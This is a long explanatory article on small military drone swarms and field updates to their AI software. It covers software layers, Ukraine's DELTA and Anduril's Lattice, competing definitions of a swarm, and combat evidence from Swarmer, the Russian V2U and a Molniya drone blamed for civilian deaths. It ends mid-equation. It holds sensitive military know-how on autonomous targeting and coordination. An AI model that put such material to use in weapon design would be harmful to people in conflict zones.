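# Swarms of small military drones and the updating of their AI software in the field

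## Small drones and the software that runs them

A small uncrewed system, or drone, is a low-cost aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle with no one aboard, cheap enough that its owner can afford to lose it. Armed forces use drones to search ground, carry supplies, lay mines, bring down other drones and attack. In the usual arrangement one person pilots one drone by radio and watches the video that comes back. A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and settle at least some of their tasks among themselves, so that one person can direct several at once. (How much they must settle among themselves before the word fits is disputed, and the next section takes that up.)

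The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which began in December 2025, aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is roughly $2,900 per drone.

The software in small drones changes much faster than the hardware. A field update is any change to the software, model, settings or mission data of a system that troops already have. Technicians can prepare and install some updates within days. An updated drone may look the same but search in a different pattern, label different things or react differently when its signal drops. Whether people can still predict, test, control and legally review the behavior of a group of these drones depends first of all on which piece of software has changed.

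### The four layers

Flight control, the lowest layer, keeps the vehicle upright and moving where it should go. It takes an instruction, such as a point on the map and a height, and readings from motion sensors, a compass, a height sensor and, when there is a signal, a satellite-navigation receiver. From these it calculates a speed for each motor hundreds of times a second, or throttle and rudder settings on a boat. This program has to run on the drone itself, because even a short delay on a radio link could tip an aircraft over. Manufacturers write some flight-control programs. Volunteers and companies maintain others as open-source projects, the best known of which are ArduPilot and PX4, so a skilled technician in a military unit can alter the code. Most users change only settings such as the top speed, the minimum height or the lost-link behaviour, which is what the drone does when it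 can no longer reach its operator or its group. It might land, hover, fly home or carry on.

The recognition model is a trained neural network that labels objects in the drone's camera, thermal or sonar data. Given a video frame, it produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1, such as "vehicle, 0.83". The surrounding program displays only the boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold shows more of the real vehicles, but also more haystacks mislabelled as vehicles. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, often millions of numbers, which contain no rule about haystacks that someone could correct. To change how the model labels objects, engineers have to retrain it, adjusting the weights on new labelled data. Retraining takes a stock of images and computing power, so a ministry or a company usually does it. The unit in the field can at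 most load the new weights file or change the threshold.

A recognition model can run on a server or on the drone itself, which is called onboard processing. An onboard model keeps working when the radio fails, but it has to fit on a small processor, and updating it means replacing the copy on every drone. A model on a server can be much larger, and replacing it once changes the results for every video feed, but it cannot analyze video that does not reach the server.

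The third layer, coordination software, divides tasks among the drones in a group, keeps them apart and adjusts to losses. It uses the group's task, each drone's position and battery level, and messages about what the others have finished to give each drone a task or a list of points, which flight control then follows. It can run on the drones, on a ground station or partly on both. The company that wrote the software, which may not be the one that built the drone, normally controls the code, while the unit sets options such as the search area and spacing. *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article in Defense One, gives the example of Hivemind, a piloting program that the American firm Shield AI is to fit to a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. The article describes a Pentagon priority of developing software that technicians can load onto any inexpensive airframe.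 If that works, drones of different designs may share the same software faults, and even identical drones may behave quite differently if they run different programs.

Battle-management software is the top layer. It combines detections, video, positions and written reports into one map, issues alerts, proposes or assigns tasks, and passes orders to people and drones. It runs mostly on servers, and people use it through laptops and phones. A central team updates the program, while thousands of users add to and correct the map throughout the day.

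Not every drone has all of these layers. Many have only flight control and a camera, and a person does the rest.

### One search, from the map to the screen

Suppose an officer wants to know whether vehicles have moved into a stretch of farmland four kilometres wide and three deep. She draws a rectangle on the map in the battle-management software and asks for a search. The software shows four free aircraft nearby, and she assigns them.

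The coordination software divides the rectangle into four strips, each one kilometre wide and three kilometres long. If the camera covers a band 200 metres across, each drone needs five passes of three kilometres to cover its strip. At ten metres a second, that takes 25 minutes, not counting turns. The software sends the waypoints for those passes to flight control, which keeps each drone on its line in the wind.

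After three passes, one drone turns back with a weak battery, leaving two passes undone. The coordination software on the other drones gives one pass to each of two neighbours, without anyone on the ground having to steer. This adds about five minutes to their flights.

Meanwhile the recognition model analyses the video. In one frame it draws a box around a shape beside a barn and labels it "truck", with a score of 0.83. The drone calculates the shape's location from its own position, height and camera angle, then sends a short message containing the label, score, location, time and a still picture. A person at a screen opens the picture and can't tell whether it shows a truck or a grain trailer under a tarpaulin, so he enters "vehicle, unknown" and publishes the report. A symbol appears on the officer's map, and she can click it to see the picture and the time.

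An error at any layer makes the same map wrong. If the position estimate is off, the symbol appears in the wrong field. If the coordination software loses track of a pass, a band of ground goes unsearched while the map shows the whole rectangle as done. If someone had raised the model's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 the evening before to reduce false alarms, the box at 0.83 would not have appeared, and the officer would have seen an empty map with no sign of why.

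### DELTA

The best-documented battle-management software in wartime use is Ukraine's DELTA. It began in 2014 with Aerorozvidka, a group of Ukrainian volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces. Their sightings went through a chain of radio calls and reached the artillery too late. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, describes how the volunteers built a shared digital map, though most of the army preferred paper maps and radios until the full-scale invasion of 2022. NATO paid for the work, according to Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group. In 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered the forces to adopt DELTA at all levels, as РБК-Україна's *Секрет українських перемог* notes. That autumn, DELTA coordinated more than 100 sea, underwater, ground and air drones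 from several countries at REPMUS, a NATO exercise.

DELTA combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images, GPS tracker signals, and data from radar and other sensors on one map, which users can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. It also has a messenger, a planning tool, a module named Mission Control for recording what each flight did, and Vezha ("tower"), which carries live video.

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, gives the fullest public description of how a sighting gets onto that map. In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, he describes an operator with thirty live feeds on one screen, picked by unit and area from a larger pool. A recognition model called Avengers runs over the connected video in the background. When it finds a probable vehicle, an alert appears beside the feed. A person then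 looks at the picture, classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, sometimes just as "car" or "unknown", and publishes it to a layer of the map. The published object carries its coordinates, time, image, source and the handle of whoever reported it. Later crews add their own sightings to the same object, and anyone in doubt can message the person who made the first entry.

Méheut and Konovalova watched the same kind of work on screen. The software framed Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to identify as one or the other in orange. A red frame marked a running soldier. A duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on every nearby unit's map.

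According to Ukrainian defence ministry figures cited by Andreasen, the Avengers model identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect an item. By that count, an operator who looks only where an alert appears will miss the other 30 percent. Neither figure covers false alarms, so it is hard to say how carefully operators should check each alert. Ukraine's engineers keep training such models on battlefield video, which a later section covers.

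In the scene in the New York Times report, DELTA automates placing a marker on an object and delivering it to everyone who may view it, but people choose who responds. Three attack drones went up within minutes of the marker's appearance. The first missed, and the duty officer passed the location and the video of the attempt to crews in two other units. Andreasen's account agrees that people make these decisions. The commander responsible for the area sets priorities and restrictions and often delegates the authority to act to the lowest level able to use it, while higher headquarters can follow events and redirect effort. DELTA is in this sense mostly a very quick shared record, although Méheut and Konovalova write that it "distributes" targets to thousands of drones, and the summary in РБК-Україна adds that it does so automatically.

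A battalion chief of staff told New York Times reporters that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applies this figure to drones, but it is one officer's estimate for artillery in one corps. A reduction is believable, given how many radio calls the map replaces, but the estimate is not a measurement of the whole force.

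The only figures on the scale of drone use are official counts. LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) gives Ukrainian defence ministry figures for missions in Mission Control up to 1 October 2026, with almost 3.6 million for reconnaissance, over 3 million to strike targets and more than 1.02 million for drone supply flights. The ministry also counts almost 500,000 missions to intercept aircraft and drones, almost 370,000 to lay mines and almost 168,000 supply runs by ground vehicles. Units entered more than 1.8 million results in September, compared with about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. Flying is very unlikely to have grown ninefold in nine months, so much of that rise probably reflects more units recording their missions.

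Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts hits on enemy drones separately from missions. It reported more than 350,000 hits between January and late September in *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized more than 350,000 enemy UAVs* (2026). Crews record each hit on video in DELTA, and Brave1, Ukraine's defence-innovation cluster, verifies it. The video evidence makes the count more reliable than a verbal claim, though only the Ukrainian side checks it.

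Andreasen argues that the US Army should license DELTA, but he also lists problems that units should practice handling: stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications, decoys, stolen accounts and lost connections to the servers. Any of these can put a symbol on the map that looks reliable but does not belong there.

### How Lattice differs

Lattice is the battle-management software of Anduril, an American defence company. Most of what is public about how it works comes from the company, including the press release in Naval News, *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*. The task in that 2026 exercise was to spot underwater drones entering a channel. A sonar made by another firm, Ultra Maritime, detected a drone and passed its track to Seabed Sentry, Anduril's underwater sensor station. The station published the track to Lattice, which passed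 it to the Navy's command system, and an operator saw it on a screen seconds later.

In that chain, no person checked the detection before it appeared in the shared picture. Anduril counts this "operator-free alert" among the two results that mattered most to it, whereas in the DELTA procedure that Andreasen describes, someone looks at the image first. A fully automated path is faster and suits a channel where few things move. However, any change to the sonar's classifier directly affects the alerts on the Navy's screen, with no reviewer to notice beforehand if they have become odd.

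Another difference is that soldiers look at DELTA directly, while Lattice fed data into the Navy's existing system. Anduril says that neither side had to write custom code for the connection. Part of Lattice runs on the underwater sensor station, so an update has to reach that equipment as well as servers. The press release includes no independent test of these claims, and the Navy has seen Lattice fail in other trials, which are covered in the discussion of human control.

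Such connecting software could spare US Army soldiers from copying information by hand. Without it, a drone crew may read a map reference out over the radio and send a screenshot to the staff, where a soldier types the details into one program and later into another, according to Andreasen's Modern War Institute article. Daniel Driscoll, the Army secretary, told the Senate in May 2026 that DELTA, unlike the US system, joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network.

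### Why forces want groups

A pilot can fly only one drone at a time by hand. Cheap drones are expendable, and one pilot can use up many in a year, so a force with 340,000 drones needs fewer than 340,000 pilots. The limit matters when a commander needs many drones in the air at once. Flying forty drones by hand over forty strips of ground takes forty pilots, often as many observers, and forty radio channels that do not interfere with one another. Training people takes far longer than making airframes. If coordination software divides the ground among the drones and flight control software steers them, the same forty drones might need only a handful of people to set the search area and look at the results.

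Jamming is the other reason to give each drone onboard processing and a share of the coordination software. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which blocks the pilot's commands and breaks up the video. A remotely piloted drone can then only follow its preset lost-link behaviour. A drone with the onboard software can finish its passes and deliver its sightings when it comes back into range.

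Forces also counter jamming in other ways, some of them simpler. From 2024 on, Ukrainian and Russian units flew drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, but each drone still needs its own pilot. Software can also keep a drone on a target that a person has already picked during the last seconds of flight, when the link is failing. According to Andreasen, experienced Ukrainian pilots frequently prefer to fly those seconds by hand because they hit more often.

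Jamming also weakens the case for swarms, because drones in a group usually communicate with one another by radio. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri that draws on interviews with soldiers and developers, concludes that limits in communication and reliability make small teams of people and machines more workable for now than autonomous swarms. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, similarly told a webinar at the end of November 2026 that drone autonomy remains short of its promise (Defense Daily, *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*). Demand for drone groups therefore exceeds what most units at the front can use.

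### The American programme and its money

The United States has tried to close that gap by buying drones in large numbers. According to Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'*, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, launched Replicator in 2023 to acquire thousands of expendable drones within two years, chiefly for the Pacific. By August 2025 the forces had hundreds. The Defense One article attributes the shortfall to drones that were unfinished, too expensive or hard to connect to existing command systems, the lack of a budget line, and a failure to obtain software that could command large mixed swarms. Late in 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. About $1 billion of this was in the regular defence budget, and the other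 $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. ExecutiveGov lists the $53.6 billion under Drone Dominance instead, so the labels are not settled. Of that sum, $4.5 billion was for "collaborative autonomy", the software that makes drones work together, and $16.9 billion was for buying the machines.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the $350 billion in defence spending that the administration wanted through reconciliation. The House had adopted a budget resolution that allowed for only $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*. In November House Republicans told Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, that the larger package had no chance of passing without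 matching cuts, although Senate leaders still called it an option. Asharq Al-Awsat's *كلفة الحرب مع إيران تعقّد حسابات الموازنة الأميركية* reports that Senate Republicans have since made no move to use reconciliation, and that if Congress extends current funding, the decision will probably slip to January, when Democrats take over both chambers.

The regular budget provides much less. The House committee's bill would give the group $1 billion (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*), and the Senate committee's bill would add $3 billion (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). Neither bill is law, but either amount would be several times what the group had a year earlier. The Pentagon is planning as though the money will come. A memo of 3 December sets milestones for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, though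 support in Congress for the new command is shaky, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

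## What makes a group of drones a swarm

A useful definition of a drone swarm sets three conditions: the drones exchange information, they make at least one decision about tasks among themselves, and the rest adjust when the group loses a member. Officials, companies and newspapers use the word "swarm" more loosely, sometimes for any attack with many drones.

The four aircraft that searched the farmland in the earlier example meet all of these, because when one turned back, the others divided its remaining passes among themselves. Suppose instead that each had followed a fixed route stored before take-off. For most of the flight, the search would have looked the same to anyone on the ground. But after one drone turned back, the other three would have finished their own strips and gone home, leaving a gap. An officer who noticed could have sent a spare drone to fill it, but she, rather than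 the drones, would have made that decision.

Some groups are borderline cases. If a computer on the ground works out every reassignment, no person makes the choice, but the drones cannot reorganise once they lose the link, so it seems better to call this central control by a machine. Drones can also exchange information without a radio. If the designers meant a drone to turn when its camera shows a neighbour turning, the two drones are exchanging a little information.

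### Where published definitions differ

Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company that writes coordination software, has a stricter definition. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports his view that every member of a swarm has complete information about all the others and can decide independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. That would exclude a group in which each drone receives information only from its nearest neighbours, even if the group searched a field well.

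Other definitions depend on size. Military experts cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* reserve the term "full-scale" swarm for hundreds of drones acting together. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* uses a much looser definition. Its simplest grade of swarm needs only some way to keep the members from all attacking the same target. The article's example is Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that entered service more than twenty years ago. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next, and so on. If people fix that order before launch, the missiles have nothing left to coordinate, so a Brimstone salvo does not meet the three conditions.

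There is a good argument against requiring a swarm to have hundreds of drones. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a definition should suit its purpose and should not guarantee that nothing meets it. They cite Britain's Ministry of Defence, which in 2017 defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Requiring hundreds of drones would similarly let people say that nobody has used a swarm in Ukraine, whatever the drones there do.

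The definition matters for field updates because drones in a swarm act on each other's reports. On fixed routes, a drone with a bad update spoils only its own flight. In a swarm, the same drone may report that it has finished a strip it never searched, and drones with good software will then skip that strip. This can happen with only three drones, so size matters little here too.

The three conditions do not specify who picks a target. Lundgren and Wood's basic definition of an autonomous weapon is a machine-based weapon that, once activated and working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A single drone can fit that description, and a swarm that only maps floods does not. People who argue about "autonomous swarms" often confuse being a swarm with being an autonomous weapon, and so count evidence for one as evidence for the other.

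### Mass attacks, fixed plans and shared controls

Hundreds of drones can arrive together without forming a swarm. Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes Russia's raids with long-range Geran drones, which mix armed aircraft with decoys and vary their routes and heights to overload Ukrainian air defences. Each drone generally follows its own assigned route, and Veselov knows of no public evidence that hundreds of them reassign targets among themselves or reorganise a raid after losses. Some of the decoys may relay communications, which would meet only the condition about exchanging information.

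He makes a similar point about Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with 117 small drones positioned deep inside Russia. The operation took eighteen months to prepare, and people coordinated it. Drones can also keep to a shared timetable without communicating in flight, as in a light show that follows a stored program. Veselov places this between a salvo and a swarm, since it may look like a swarm from the ground.

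One person can also control several drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that an assault battalion uses to carry cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says the system doubled the battalion's deliveries within a month, but it does not give the starting number.

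This is the hardest everyday case to classify. The software divides the airspace, and the drones depend on secure communications. But the ministry doesn't mention the drones agreeing on tasks among themselves or taking over from one that fails, so its description fits group control rather than a swarm. Group control still saves labour. Human pilots start to struggle at about five drones at once, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

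Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, comes a little closer to being a swarm. According to The Straits Times, its drones find their own way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. The drones exchange information, but it is unclear what they decide with it. The same article calls Israel's use of drones to hunt for rocket crews in Gaza in 2021 the first combat swarm, but acknowledges that it is unclear how those drones communicated. Without knowing that, nobody can check whether they met any serious definition of a swarm.

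### Swarmer in combat

The clearest case of a combat swarm comes from Ukrainian units that use Swarmer's software. Most public accounts trace back to one Wall Street Journal report, so articles that repeat its figures do not independently confirm them. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the report's opening scene, in which three drones flew to a Russian position in the dark and chose among themselves when to attack.

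*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same report, describes a swarm in which one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The operator sets the search zone, marks targets in the scout's video, orders the strike and can abort the mission. The software then determines when each bomber acts, taking account of its distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs. If a drone drops out, another takes over its task, according to The Decoder. A planner, a navigator and a pilot do work that used to take nine people.

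That meets all three conditions, on a very small scale. A person chooses the target, and the drones then decide the order and timing.

An operator has less control over a swarm than over a single drone. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, which gives an enemy less to detect or jam. Kupriienko goes further and says that the operator of a swarm, unlike that of a single drone, cannot intervene when something goes wrong. The two accounts are compatible if he means that the operator cannot steer individual drones out of trouble but can still call off the whole mission. With one transmission a minute, an order to abort could arrive nearly a minute late.

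According to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, a Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used Swarmer's system more than a hundred times over the past year. The Decoder gives the hundred missions as the total for the whole system. Most missions used three drones, and some used as many as eight. Swarmer has successfully tested groups of up to 25 and was preparing a test with 100. The company says the limit is 690 drones, nearly thirty times the number in its largest successful test.

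Straight Arrow News mentions a much larger count of more than 10,000 missions, and Kryzhanivska gives a reported figure of more than 100,000 since April 2024. Those numbers describe use of the company's technology in general and are not counts of swarm missions. It can also be unclear whether a claim comes from a soldier or from the seller. The summaries agree on a line about setting the target and letting the drones do the rest, but *Drone Swarms Go to War* attributes it to the officer and Straight Arrow News attributes it to Kupriienko.

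Swarmer's two chief executives describe the human role differently. In AFP's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, Alex Fink, who heads the company in the United States, says the technology is "definitely not at the point" where people can trust it to decide what is a valid target. Either pilots take manual control once the drones reach an area, or operators select the targets and the drones strike them.

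In Kryzhanivska's article, Kupriienko gives the hypothetical example of sending ten drones into an area to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment. He says that whoever sets the task remains responsible for making sure no civilians are there, as with artillery, and that the drones do not decide independently what to do because they follow priorities set by people. But a recognition model would still have to judge whether a shape is a tank, which looks very much like the decision Fink wants to leave to humans. Kupriienko was describing a concept, whereas the Journal's account of actual missions fits Fink's version.

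### The Russian V2U

The V2U is a small winged Russian drone with attack and reconnaissance versions. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from aircraft that Ukrainian forces recovered. The main public study is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in April 2026.

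V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 carried LTE modems, which send data over mobile-phone networks. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. They still had a camera, a laser altimeter and an onboard computer able to run a recognition model. Some V2Us also had distinctive markings painted on their wings.

The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could steer those aircraft or approve their attacks after launch. It does not by itself show that they chose their own targets, since a drone without a radio might just fly to stored coordinates. To show that, CSIS relies on the recovered computers and software and on Ukrainian intelligence reports, which describe the drone as able to search for and select targets. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

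The evidence for a swarm is weaker. CSIS reports that six or seven V2Us can fly in formation, and that when air defences bring one down, the others evade and then regroup. The study suggests that the drones recognise one another by their wing markings, but says nobody can confirm this inference. The Straits Times interprets the colours as an order of attack. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next, with the orange drone switching to the first target if it sees the red one miss. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may move ahead of its turn and lead its followers with it.

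Either arrangement would satisfy the three conditions, with the drones using sight instead of radio. But the two would fail in different ways, so predicting how a new recognition model would change the group's behaviour requires knowing whether the cameras also read the wings.

CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left a planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, formed a circle and then began coordinated attacks. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* traces what appears to be the same event to one observer, Serhii Flash, who posts about the drones on Telegram. He reported seven drones circling over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then diving towards cars and people in the marketplace.

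This was months before anyone recovered a V2U without a modem. Calibre Defence, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, notes that an operator could then fly the drone by hand over a Ukrainian mobile network, so human involvement is hard to rule out. A witness in the village also could not have known what mission the drones had been flying before they turned. The witness saw the drones circle and dive, but it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that they decided to do so as a group.

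CSIS says Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, but doesn't say how many there were. Reports attribute three deaths in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a different drone, flying alone.

### Single drones that follow or choose a target

A drone made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, does not meet the definition of a swarm at all. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot steered the drone by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick, and the drone followed the car by itself. On this drone, the software takes over for about the last 500 metres.

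Engineers call this terminal guidance. The drone exchanges no information with other drones and has no group to adjust, so a hundred launched at once would still be a hundred separate drones. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the model, and the company's head, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told AFP that swarms are "totally overhyped". His company sells an alternative to swarms, but he has a point that autonomy in navigation or target selection doesn't require one.

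A single drone may be able to select its own target. In Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software then selected a target by itself. Ukrainian specialists believe it was aiming for propane tanks but hit a nearby building. Lrytas' *Visiškai autonominis Rusijos DI dronas su „Nvidia“ moduliu Ukrainoje nužudė tris civilius* (2026) identifies the drones the investigators examined as Molniyas, a cheap Russian type on which an operator normally locks the target first.

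The evidence for autonomy here is good but indirect. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, the computers that reporters saw came from two other drones, which had failed to explode in earlier attacks. The lack of control antennas would be weak evidence on its own, because the drones could have been following stored routes. Unencrypted code on a recovered module was stronger evidence, because it listed types of object that the software had learned to recognise and attack. Bondar called the deaths the first documented civilian deaths of this kind, if the findings hold up. Her earlier mention of V2U casualties may not conflict with this, because casualties include the wounded.

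### How far combat use has come

The strongest claims come from sources with a commercial or military interest in making them. In *NATO Drones*, Fink, an executive at Swarmer, and Westlake (2026) write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO must follow quickly. In July 2026, TASS relayed an article from the Russian defence ministry's magazine under the title *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*. The article claimed that groups of 20 to 30 Geran drones had divided scouting, decoy and strike roles among themselves and overloaded Ukrainian defences by 300 to 400 percent.

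TASS is a state news agency quoting a state journal, so this is one official claim. Even if the percentage is right, it doesn't show how the drones divided their roles. Thirty drones arriving together would strain air defences whether or not they communicated with each other. Writing a month later, Veselov judged that the Geran raids involved large numbers of drones but no true coordination.

From 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt promoted a system in which a large drone would direct up to ten smaller ones, and the drones would pass tasks and leadership among themselves in flight. CSIS found no publicly verifiable evidence that such a system had been fielded, and its Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm any use. Chinese demonstrations reported by state media call for the same caution. Film of many drones flying together cannot show whether they are dividing tasks among themselves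 or following a stored plan.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale by early June 2025. It cited footage from early 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. It also quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called machine vision on front-line drones "raw". Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the software handled moving targets badly, that trees could confuse it, and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles.

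Those judgments are about eighteen months old, and the V2Us without modems came later. But the institute's point was about scale, and it had itself reported Russian tests with groups of two to six drones with coloured wings. Later evidence mostly supports its point. In an AFP report of May 2026, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre said swarms were being tested, and the deputy commander-in-chief described the existing projects as growing but "not large-scale".

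In her study, Bondar treats the V2U as probably fully autonomous, but she also said in November, according to Defense Daily, that autonomy remains short of its promise. Both can be true, because a force may launch drones that choose their own targets long before those drones choose well or work in large numbers.

The combat evidence so far supports swarms of three to eight drones in which people choose the target and authorise the attack, while the drones determine which goes first, when, and which takes over after a loss. This evidence comes largely from one officer's account of his unit and from the company that supplied it. The V2U may operate in swarms of six or seven that also select their targets, but their coordination as a group is inferred. No public, independent evidence yet shows dozens or hundreds of drones dividing up tasks among themselves in combat.

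## How the drones in a swarm divide work and stay together

Coordination software can keep drones together without collisions by following a few rules about distance and speed. Dividing tasks is harder, because two drones with different information can each select a sensible task and still search the same field. How often that happens depends on where the software runs and how many of the group's messages get through.

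### Planner, leader or neighbours

In central planning, one computer, in a ground station or on one of the aircraft, collects reports from all the drones and works out each drone's tasks. Because it has all the reports, it can compare plans for the whole swarm and pick the best.

In a leader-follower swarm, one drone has the route and the others keep a set distance and direction from it. A follower needs only the leader's position, which it can get from a short radio message or its own camera. This works well for moving a group from one place to another but does little to divide up a search.

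In decentralised coordination, every drone runs the same kind of program, exchanges messages with any drones in range and works out its own task.

| Arrangement | What the radio network must provide | If an ordinary drone drops out | If the planner or leader drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | A path between every drone and the planner | The planner gives its task to another drone | No new tasks arrive, and the drones finish their last orders or follow their lost-link behaviour |
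| Leader with followers | The leader's position, by radio or by sight | A gap opens in the formation | The followers need a rule for picking a new leader, or the formation breaks up |
| Decentralised | Links between neighbours that together join the whole group | Its neighbours take over the task once they register the loss | No single drone is essential, but a broken network can leave two groups with separate plans |

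Kolluri, Waheed and Hasnain (2026), in *FISC*, write that central schemes require every member's full state to be available to all the others. That may be true of a tight formation, but a planner that only assigns sectors can work with much less information.

The other drones in a swarm cannot tell whether a silent drone has crashed or only lost its radio, so designers set how long a drone can be silent before the group treats it as lost. If the wait is too short, a neighbour flies to search ground that the silent drone is already covering. If it is too long, the ground a crashed drone was covering stays unsearched. The wait is a setting, so a field update can change how the whole group behaves after a loss without changing the code.

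Many designs mix these arrangements. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a hierarchy in which planning programs set goals for lower-level programs that control the vehicles, and reports using it to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues explain that some of them had earlier monitored a swarm from one central point. They chose to distribute the coordination instead because the earlier approach depended on that point.

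### Flocking

The best-known rules for moving as a group come from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to show a flock of birds without drawing each bird's path by hand, so he gave every simulated bird the same three rules, with the most important first:

1. Collision avoidance: steer away from nearby flockmates.
2. Velocity matching: fly at the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
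3. Flock centring: stay close to nearby flockmates.

Collision avoidance uses only the neighbours' positions, while velocity matching uses only their speed and heading. A bird that matches its neighbours' velocity is unlikely to hit them soon, so it rarely has to swerve.

Suppose a drone is six metres from the neighbour on its right, the minimum gap is ten metres, and most of the group is further to the right. Flock centring would turn the drone right, towards the group, but collision avoidance takes precedence and turns it left. Once the gap reaches ten metres, flock centring can turn the drone back towards the group. These two rules keep the group together without a leader or a stored formation.

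To find each bird's neighbours, Reynolds's program compared it with every other bird, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the flock's size. He doubted that animals do this, because herring form schools up to 17 miles long. He suggested that a bird may attend mainly to its two or three nearest neighbours. Drones can also attend mainly to their nearest neighbours, using radio messages or cameras that estimate distance.

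Flocking rules do not divide up a search. The flock's path is also hard to set in advance because it emerges from many small reactions. Reynolds, who called his simulated birds "boids", complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". A later section discusses whether anyone can predict a swarm's behaviour.

More recent work tries to control the flow of the group directly. Kolluri and colleagues treated about 1,000 simulated quadcopters as a fluid moving through a passage 15 metres long that narrowed from three metres to one and a half. The drones exchanged no messages, and each took its velocity from a flow pattern that the researchers had calculated for that part of the passage. The match with a fluid simulation was loose, with normalised errors of 0.15 to 0.9 for velocity and 0.61 to 0.98 for density, where zero would be perfect. The result supports the idea that a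 very large group can keep its shape without radio. It does not yet show that a group could do so in wind, because the theory assumes that every drone flies at exactly its assigned velocity.

### Agreement by averaging

Flocking drones end up with similar speeds without ever settling on a number. Sometimes a group needs one, such as the height from which to photograph the ground so that all the pictures have the same scale. Each drone can start with its own preferred height and repeatedly move it part of the way towards its neighbours' heights:

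xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + ε × Σ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

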